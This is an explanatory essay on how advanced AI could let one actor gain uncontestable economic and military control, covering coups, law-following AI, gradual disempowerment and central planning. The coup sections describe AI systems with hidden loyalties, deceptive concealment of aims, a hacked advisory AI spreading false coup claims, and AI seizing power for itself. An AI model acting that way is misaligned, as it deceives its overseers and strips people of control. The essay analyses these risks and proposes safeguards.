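# How advanced automation could concentrate economic and military control in a single actor

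## What control by a single actor means, and why power is spread out today

AI-driven concentration of power is a hypothetical outcome in which one government, company or small group uses artificial intelligence (AI) to gain control that nobody else can contest. Today, a president, general or chief executive acts through large numbers of other people, who can refuse, resign, strike, vote or rebel. If machines did the same work, whoever commanded them would depend on far fewer people. Researchers disagree about how likely this outcome is, how quickly it could come, and whether existing institutions would stop it.

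The extreme case is full automation, in which machines can do nearly all cognitive and physical work more cheaply than people. Parts of the argument apply with much less automation. A government that has automated its police and tax offices has little need for police officers or clerks, even if people still cut hair and teach children.

### Monopoly, dictatorship and world dominance

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Many people and organisations already have power in this sense. Concentration of power is a narrower term for a change that lets one actor or a very small group impose decisions that others can no longer check or reverse.

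The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, but it does not have this kind of control. It can raise its prices and choose which customers to serve first. However, like any monopolist, it controls only one market and is subject to laws made by others. Taiwan's government can regulate it, it cannot tax anyone or jail a critic, and a rival with enough money can build its own factories.

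A dictator also controls the law. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do. Cambodians had no means of stopping the regime, but its absolute power was limited to one country, and Vietnam was able to stop it. The Vietnamese army invaded at the end of 1978 and took the capital within weeks.

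If one actor dominated the world, no country could hold out against it as Vietnam did against the United States. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

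A singleton is a way of organising the world, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead that could bring one about. Either can exist without the other. States could form a world government by treaty, without conquest, and Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, along with a world dictatorship. A country could also hold a decisive lead and choose not to use it.

The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor with advanced AI might disarm its opponents, dates it from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. The Soviet Union, helped by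 its spies, then built its own arsenal.

Whether the United States ever held a decisive advantage is debatable. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant suggested that America could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The reply is convincing for 1945, when America had a handful of bombs, but less so for 1950, when it had hundreds. In any case, the power to destroy a country is not enough to dominate it. Russia and the United States can each devastate the other today, but neither can rule the other. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar because the dominant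 party may also have to be safe from present and future attack.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more testable definition of the term. An actor has the advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while it continues to develop its own. A weapon that a democracy would never use therefore gives it no decisive advantage, though the same weapon might give one to a terrorist group.

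### Who could end up in control

The single actor could be a state, a bloc of states, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI models), a small group inside any of these, or an AI system acting for itself. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, says a company, a country or a coalition of countries could be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It lists "not much" as one possible outcome, in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments adapt without difficulty.

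As Grace pointed out in the discussion of the atomic bomb, even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. The scientists who built the bombs and the pilots who could drop them needed each other. A country can gain enormously on its rivals while its own parliament, courts and army still constrain its leaders. To rule the world, a handful of people would have to escape the checks inside their own country or company as well as those from outside.

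The arguments below mainly concern people whose AI systems obey them. A larger and older literature covers AI systems that seize power for their own ends.

### From Good to the study of human power grabs

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid, accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and from 2001 the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that the process might take days or hours and end in human extinction.

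Bostrom's 2005 note, published in a philosophy journal the next year, sets out the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom judged it more likely true than not, based partly on a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak support, because the number of sovereign states has grown several times over since 1945 and larger units have never merged into one. He also thought that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control.

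The note already mentions the human version of the danger, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. For years afterwards, though, most attention went to the AI itself and to how fast its capabilities might grow. Participants in Grace's discussion started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One objected that the figure was too high, since a project could steal wealth or aim at a small, well-chosen target such as the world's armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would yield only a modest fraction of world output, and that a firm so rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing other people's. He saw little reason to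 treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very rapidly.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* forecast that the United States and China would race to build AGI and that the US government would partly nationalise the work. Since 2025 a small group of researchers has studied human power grabs directly, including AI-enabled coups. Rose Hadshar of Forethought first published the 80,000 Hours profile in April 2025. In 2026 Stead and Hobbs proposed a stricter test for the extreme case: AI must enable the power, its holder must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it.

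### How power is distributed now

No actor is close to that level of control. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts 2026 output at $32.6 trillion for the United States and $21.6 trillion for China, or about 25 and 17 percent of the world total. The European Union, the largest bloc that is not itself a country, has about 18 percent by Gallup's figures. The American share is now slightly above the quarter that 80,000 Hours gave as the maximum for any country, but it depends on measuring output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, China's economy is larger by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026).

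Companies are far smaller. Amazon, the largest by sales, took in just over $700 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That equals 0.6 percent of the $118 trillion of world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) records for that year. This overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from others, which the output figures count only once. The 500 largest companies, with 70 million employees, have combined revenue equal to a little over a third of world output, which overstates their share in the same way.

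Political power is spread less evenly. 80,000 Hours counts over two billion people living in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. Still, no single institution makes all the important decisions, and even the most powerful government has to take others into account.

The exception is the hardware that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If AI becomes the main source of wealth and force, an actor with a small share of the world economy could therefore hold a large share of the most important resource. However, these are separate companies at different points in a supply chain, and each needs the others.

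AI systems in late 2026 can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a working day, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. James Tillman describes in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) how some systems keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even far beyond the most they used per task in training. An owner of more chips can therefore get better results from the same model. Full automation remains a long way off, and people still build houses, nurse the sick and serve in armies.

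### What keeps it dispersed, and how each restraint could fail

People in power need the cooperation of others. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and Stead and Hobbs argue that chief executives depend on their boards in the same way. Ordinary people have been able to bargain with their labour, taxes and military service. These checks on power weaken if AI systems do the work and obey whoever controls them.

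Knowledge is scattered too. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot gather the local knowledge an economy depends on, such as which machine is about to break, what a customer would accept instead, or where a lorry stands idle. This "knowledge problem" gives even a dictator a reason to leave many decisions to others, and it limits how much one firm can manage well. AI that could collect and use such details at scale might ease that limit.

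Constitutions divide authority among legislatures, courts and voters, and even a ruler who escapes all three eventually dies. Emergency powers are a known weak point in constitutional checks because they legally allow an executive to act in a crisis without the usual consent or review. The ratchet effect is the idea that governments give up only some of these powers after the crisis ends. Crises in an automated economy might move too fast for a legislature to follow. In an interview that Qureshi summarised, Hadshar doubts that checks which evolved over centuries to suit human speeds will simply carry over to AI.

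If every check inside a country fails, the result is a dictatorship, but the rest of the world can still limit the damage. Bostrom lists several ways this can happen: competitors overtake a badly run state, its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, better-run societies offer a model for reform or revolution, and other states may invade. None of these limits would apply to a bad singleton, a single actor in control of the whole world.

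Whether rivals can catch up with a leader depends heavily on technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology through trade, copying, leaks or espionage. In AI, one channel is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Diffusion usually takes time, and how far a delay sets a rival back depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, but if it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. This multiple, measured against the next best systems, is the leader's capability lead. An intelligence explosion could widen it enormously even if the gap in months stayed the same.

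Their combined size also protects other countries, since even the largest economy produces only a quarter of world output. At ordinary growth rates, no country could change that quickly. But the first country to enter superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time, might come to produce more than all the others combined.

The last restraint is force. A state with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike can make conquest do an attacker more harm than good, however wealthy the attacker is. AI would remove this restraint only if it helped an attacker find and destroy those weapons, block them in flight, or cut off the leaders who could order their use.

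## When rulers no longer need workers, officials and soldiers

If a president wants to jail the opposition, a minister has to sign the warrants, officials have to find the addresses, and police officers have to make the arrests. Any of them can refuse, or resist more quietly by losing the file, asking for a legal opinion or calling a journalist.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn Congress against Nixon, who left office within ten months.

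Officials and workers can defeat people who have already seized the capital city. Troops seized Berlin for the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp in March 1920. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off transport, water and electricity. Kapp fled after four days.

Bargaining over labour, taxes and military service works more slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this bargaining made states more responsive to their people. A government that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights.

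None of this guarantees decent government, since dictators have usually found enough willing officers and clerks. But they have had to pay, watch and worry about those people. The political scientist Milan Svolik's work on authoritarian rule explains why rulers both need and fear their security forces, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies that work to AI.

### Why soldiers join a coup

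Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to a review in War on the Rocks. They joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers. Singh found that the record fits neither the common view that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, nor the view that the side more popular among officers wins, as in an election.

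Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. The coup succeeds if every officer expects the rest to defect and collapses if every officer expects them to stay loyal, because siding with the majority is safest. Plotters therefore try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Coups led by senior officers succeed more often, according to a review in Australian Outlook. That fits the theory, because a general can make such a claim more believable than a captain can.

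The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh puts too much weight on control of information. Several coups have failed even though the plotters took over national broadcasting, including the 2016 attempt against President Erdoğan of Turkey. The Turkish case is weaker evidence against Singh than it looks, because Erdoğan appeared on a private television channel by video call that night, and holding one broadcaster did not let the plotters control what officers and citizens believed.

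Singh's account also suggests how much automation plotters would need. Suppose officers will side with a coup once they expect 30 percent of the armed forces to support it. In an all-human army, the plotters must appear to have that much support among the soldiers. If machines that obey the plotters make up 20 percent of the force, they need the apparent support of only one in eight human soldiers. If machines make up 30 percent, they need no human soldiers, because each officer can see that the machines alone provide enough support. An army could therefore become vulnerable to a coup of this kind while most of its soldiers were still human.

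### Three risk factors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out three risk factors for a coup made possible by AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber attack and political strategy, and that can operate robots as well as computers.

One risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader and puts that person's orders above everything else. Leaders could want this without planning a coup. A president may find civil servants slow and obstructive, and a chief executive may think extra ethical rules make AI engineers less productive. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to demand obedience from military AI. A crisis could weaken scrutiny, especially if the leader already holds emergency powers.

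A leader could use AI workers to abuse state power before any robot soldiers existed. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone.

Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks executives of frontier AI companies are the most likely to benefit, though officials, senior employees or foreign governments might also try to create such systems. Researchers have already shown that AI models can conceal their aims, but in early 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. That could change if auditors fall behind developers, because an auditor with weaker AI than the company it inspects, or without full access to the company's models and training records,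 could miss a hidden loyalty.

The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought estimates that if AI reached the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Many people with similar systems could keep one another in check, but access may narrow. Rising training costs could force some companies to drop out, a government could merge the remaining projects, and AI that improves AI could put one project far ahead. Many employees at AI companies can use the best models today because they need them for their work. If AI takes over the research, access may be limited to senior executives.

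Exclusive access could help even with a traditional coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few conspirators hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The conspirators would be "making a fact" in Singh's sense, with far better reach than the Turkish plotters had.

### From an automated army to a coup

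Forethought describes several routes to a coup, including one in which a company secretly builds its own weapons. In the simplest, a head of state automates the army openly, with official approval, and reveals the purpose only at the end.

A leader who wants to seize power without human soldiers first needs machines that can do a soldier's job. Current military AI mostly helps people decide what to do. In the war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The article forecasts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to cyber operations. The leader would still need robots for physical tasks such as surrounding a parliament, and the plan fails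 if they remain too clumsy or too expensive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but it accepts that the robots still need significant technical progress.

The army must then buy such machines in quantity and let them act without human operators. Armed forces have good reasons to go slowly, since an unreliable weapon endangers its own side, but Forethought argues that fear of a rival could rush them. Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) also describes the race to put AI into command systems as accelerating and warns that it is becoming hard to reverse. However, evidence about command software gives little indication of how soon armies will replace infantry. Forethought's better argument is that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters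 kept other units from intervening. Slow automation across the whole army would therefore give little protection if the units around the capital were automated first.

Next, the machines have to put the leader's orders first. This could happen through neglect, if designers train them to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. Legislators could refuse to pay for such a system, and generals could insist on the normal chain of command. The main safeguard Forethought proposes is a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, or large operations could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them.

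More tentatively, Forethought suggests barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and fitting them with an off-switch that works independently of the AI. But a plotter who gained control of the off-switch could disable the units that opposed him.

For a coup to succeed, the military's machines have to obey its leader and the human units have to stand aside. The leader must then keep the country running. Someone who had automated only the army would face the same strikes and uncooperative civil servants as Kapp did in 1920. Forethought expects AI workers to replace the strikers, but that requires automation far beyond the armed forces.

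The chances of success at these steps are linked, so multiplying separate probabilities for them would be a mistake. A leader with exclusive access to superhuman advice could use it at every stage, from making the legal case for controlling the machines to choosing which units to automate. One strong safeguard, such as divided command, could also block the whole plan even if the other steps went well.

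### Would the machines refuse?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who is losing an election. She orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse that order and could go to prison for obeying it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. That paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users without legal limits.

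O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's alternative is law-following AI, which serves its user but refuses to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. Congress could make this a condition of funding by requiring agencies to show that their AI agents pass a specified test before using them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan consider this rule essential for surveillance, policing, prosecution and prisons. They would also make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights, because legal duties currently apply only to persons. The proposal extends an old principle that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces to agency law, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves.

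AI companies have taken steps in this direction. OpenAI's published rules tell its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models counts a global takeover by a group using AI, including Anthropic or its employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. It allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, but also tells it to be cautious about independent action because it often has little context and may be the target of deliberate deception. A president's lawyers could exploit that caution by inventing an emergency. An army could also order a specialised model with different rules.

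Current chatbots do not reliably refuse to help users gain power at others' expense. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. When the user wanted to gain power at someone else's expense, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time on average. Refusals rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. Across all the power-related requests, individual models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent.

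The rise in refusals is encouraging, but models still gave some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. This does not show that the same models would help with a coup, because the requests named no method, many concerned ordinary settings such as workplaces, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A military robot would also be trained differently and would receive orders without a surrounding conversation.

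Better training would still leave the question of what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each call the other's orders illegal. Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to decide, and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which would give the authors enormous power.
- It could defer to a committee or court, whose members could then stage a coup of their own.
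- It could interpret the text for itself, and a plotter might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Forethought recommends testing AI systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone deploys them. This would catch many errors, but someone plotting to seize power needs only one gap that the testers missed.

Some steps that help a coup may also be legal, and a leader with a loyal majority can change the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many offences depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to machines. Law-following AI would probably work best against crude orders, such as an order to kill a rival, and would offer less protection against a patient president who stays just inside the law.

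Someone also has to check that the government is using law-following systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI companies are poorly positioned to check this, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and technical staff to check either.

### Can a plotter trust the machines?

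A ruler who replaces his generals with AI still depends on whoever built and maintains it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* makes this point about Svolik's dilemma, arguing that AI increases what the state can do but makes its leader dependent on agents and providers. The AI might secretly obey the chief executive of the company that built it, or pursue goals of its own. The ruler could use another AI system to check it, but would then have to trust that system.

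The risk that AI systems will seize power for themselves should deter some plotters, but a leader who wrongly trusted the systems might go ahead anyway. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed until the systems took over. People who launch ordinary coups also risk prison or execution, yet more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

The difficulty gives leaders a selfish reason to support safeguards against hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends independent audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data, and security that restrains even a company's most senior executives. It also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI projects, so that one compromised developer could not control the whole force. Rulers who fear coups have long divided their soldiers among rival forces for similar reasons. *Compute-Sovereignty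 Capture* adds that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery, a condition that three suppliers renting the same data centre would not meet.

Forethought proposes countering exclusive access by sharing strategic AI widely, and sharing more dangerous capabilities with auditors, legislators from all major parties and other trusted groups. Wider access to cyber or weapons expertise also creates risks, so Forethought would restrict military capabilities but have several government bodies oversee them.

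A determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. Forethought argues that they would still help, because removing some of them would require the consent of other powerful people, and because many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if power were easy to seize. This argument seems plausible for an executive who happens to gain unusual access, but it is less persuasive for an elected leader who has already taken control of the courts and the legislature.

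### Losing control without a plot

In most democracies that fail today, elected leaders weaken courts, electoral bodies and the press one by one, without a military coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less deliberate process, gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if nobody wants the result.

The process begins when firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. As wages shrink, people lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their influence as customers. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens. To keep up with rival states, they also automate their offices, courts and security forces. Crime may fall and services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on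 AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and the police can anticipate protests and stop them.

Automating the work of workers, officials and soldiers would remove the people who might have resisted a power grab. A president who inherited an automated state would not need the cooperation of clerks or have to fear a general strike. But automation would not necessarily put one person in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems that nobody effectively directs.

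Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters could not be relied on to notice and stop this, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and countries or firms that held back would lose ground to those that did not. The outcome depends heavily on how long AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long plateau would leave people in many jobs and give legislatures time to respond.

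### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because doing so is profitable or because those people can threaten their hold on power. Educated workers produce more and pay more tax. AI that replaced labour would be more like oil. It would need enormous capital, a few actors would control it, and its owners could grow rich without a productive population. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that live off income from resources like oil. Many of these countries suffer from a "resource curse" of slow growth, poverty and unaccountable government.

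The record of these states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s until at least 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, a democracy, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil.

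Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from a narrow source. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But this test has limits, because by their figures the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, almost the same share as Norway gets from oil, and it is one of the five poorest countries in the world. Decades of war and weak government explain more of the difference between the two countries than the source of their revenue does.

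The quality of a state's institutions before the money arrives and its rulers' fear of revolt seem to matter more. A 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats in the Gulf built welfare states when their people posed a credible threat. Oman's sultan, for example, faced an armed rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970.

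Rich democracies may be better protected from the resource curse, because they would receive AI revenue with working courts, parliaments and tax offices already in place, as Norway did with oil. However, Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and it still needs Norwegians as soldiers and officials. Even the worst oil states need some people to run the wells and guard the palace. No country has yet had a government that needed its people for neither money nor force. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI, partly because AI will not run out as oil does, so governments will have less reason to diversify. They also doubt that revolt would still frighten an autocrat who had pervasive surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

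Their remedies are strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps human work at its centre. Kulveit and colleagues warn that sharing out the profits instead could deepen citizens' dependence on the government, which would provide their income but no longer need their taxes. They recommend tracking AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions to show how far the shift has gone.

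## Why AI could favour central planning and a few large owners

A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would still have to run an economy. Someone has to decide how much steel to make, which hospital gets a new scanner, and how to replace a coffee shipment lost at sea. In market economies millions of people make these decisions separately, and many economists believe no central office could make them as well. If AI let a central office do so, a single government or company could manage far more than any has before. AI could also concentrate wealth more directly, if a few companies owned the chips and models that did most of the work.

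### The debate over socialist planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan its economy rationally. If the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells machines, so machines have no market prices. Planners then cannot tell whether steel would do more good in a railway or a dam. The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They would set a price for each good, raise it if buyers wanted more than producers supplied, and lower it if goods piled up.

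Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Officials who collect statistics have to lump together goods that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be what matters to a decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make such decisions.

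That person also needs to fit his plans to everyone else's, which he can do by watching prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know that the mine closed, and they don't need to.

Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, while the market was slow and prone to booms and slumps. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

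Computers are now billions of times faster than those of 1967, but speed answers only half of the objection, because a planner also needs accurate data. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a simulated planner with two simulated markets in economies with 150 industries. On a scale that combined shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the better market 0.27. But the simulation avoided the data problem by giving the planner a complete table of the inputs each industry needed, which the firms in the market did not use. In a typical simulated economy, two-fifths of the industries had no firm at all. Fernández Salguero warns that such choices favoured the planner and that the result does not establish that planning works better.

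At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. It wrote in 2026 that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and that a centralised intelligence would face the same difficulty as a human planner (quoted from the Wall Street Journal by the Café Hayek blogger DBx, 2026). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready.

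### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. They start with a small business, such as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Either headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns her own.

Ownership matters because contracts cannot cover everything. A café manager can spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort or guarantee her a reward for it. In the model, the three parties first settle who owns the cafés, then choose how much effort to put in, and finally bargain over the income. Each keeps only part of what their own effort earns, so everyone puts in less effort than would be best for the group. Output is higher under whichever ownership arrangement gives them stronger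 reasons to make an effort.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort rises when someone runs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing, and if it is 2, the value doubles. The local autonomy parameter, α (alpha), is the fraction of her effort's value, before any coordination gain, that she could still get by running her café without headquarters.

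Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it would add across every order in which the three could join the business. A manager's reward for extra effort therefore depends partly on what she could earn with headquarters alone and partly on what she could earn by herself.

Take as one unit the value that a little extra effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and a single café. If headquarters owns both cafés, she gets λ/6 from her dealings with it. If she owns her café, she gets 1/6 from those dealings plus α/2, because she could walk away and run the café herself. She gets a further amount from the cooperation of all three, but that is the same under either arrangement. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both sides by six gives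 the condition in the paper:

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose a manager on her own could get a fifth of the value of her effort, so α is 0.2. The threshold is then 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. If running the cafés together doubles the value of her effort, λ is 2 and central ownership produces more. If coordination adds only 30 percent, λ is 1.3 and she would work harder as an owner. Central ownership might still produce more in that case, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so a λ above the threshold is sufficient but not necessary.

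In the model, a manager works harder after losing ownership of her café because she still bargains for a share of the income, and coordination makes that income more sensitive to her effort. Real employees often have less bargaining power than she does.

### When headquarters learns what the manager knows

So far, headquarters could run a café without its manager. Now suppose that each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters falls out with one manager, owning her building does it no good. Only the other manager's café still works, so she and headquarters have no coordination gain to bargain over. A manager gets 1/6 if headquarters owns her café and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns it, while headquarters has the same incentives in both cases. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, so this bargaining model reaches Hayek's conclusion.

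Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make local knowledge transferable. AI can read paper archives and operating records that nobody had time to search. It can also learn skills from examples, such as recordings of how good call-centre staff handle complaints, and find patterns that no person knew, as fraud-detection systems do. Hayek's local trader might have known about surplus stock or a half-empty lorry, but Walmart's analysts in Arkansas may now see both in their data before the local manager does.

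Tacit knowledge is hard to write down as rules, so it is important that AI can learn from examples. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes AI as storing something like tacit knowledge in a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Although people cannot read this knowledge out of the parameters, a company can run many copies of the model at once, while a skilled baker can work in only one kitchen.

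Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the building, and central ownership is again better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Transferability removes Hayek's obstacle but doesn't guarantee that central ownership is better. Someone also has to collect the knowledge, and a manager who expects to lose her bargaining power has good reason to withhold it, though her employer may get around this by recording her work.

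Headquarters also has to process everything it learns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N local managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their businesses at a time. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only ten cafés justifies central control only if λ is above 12. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can handle 50, and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100. By this reasoning, a faster AI could justify central control even if coordination became no more valuable.

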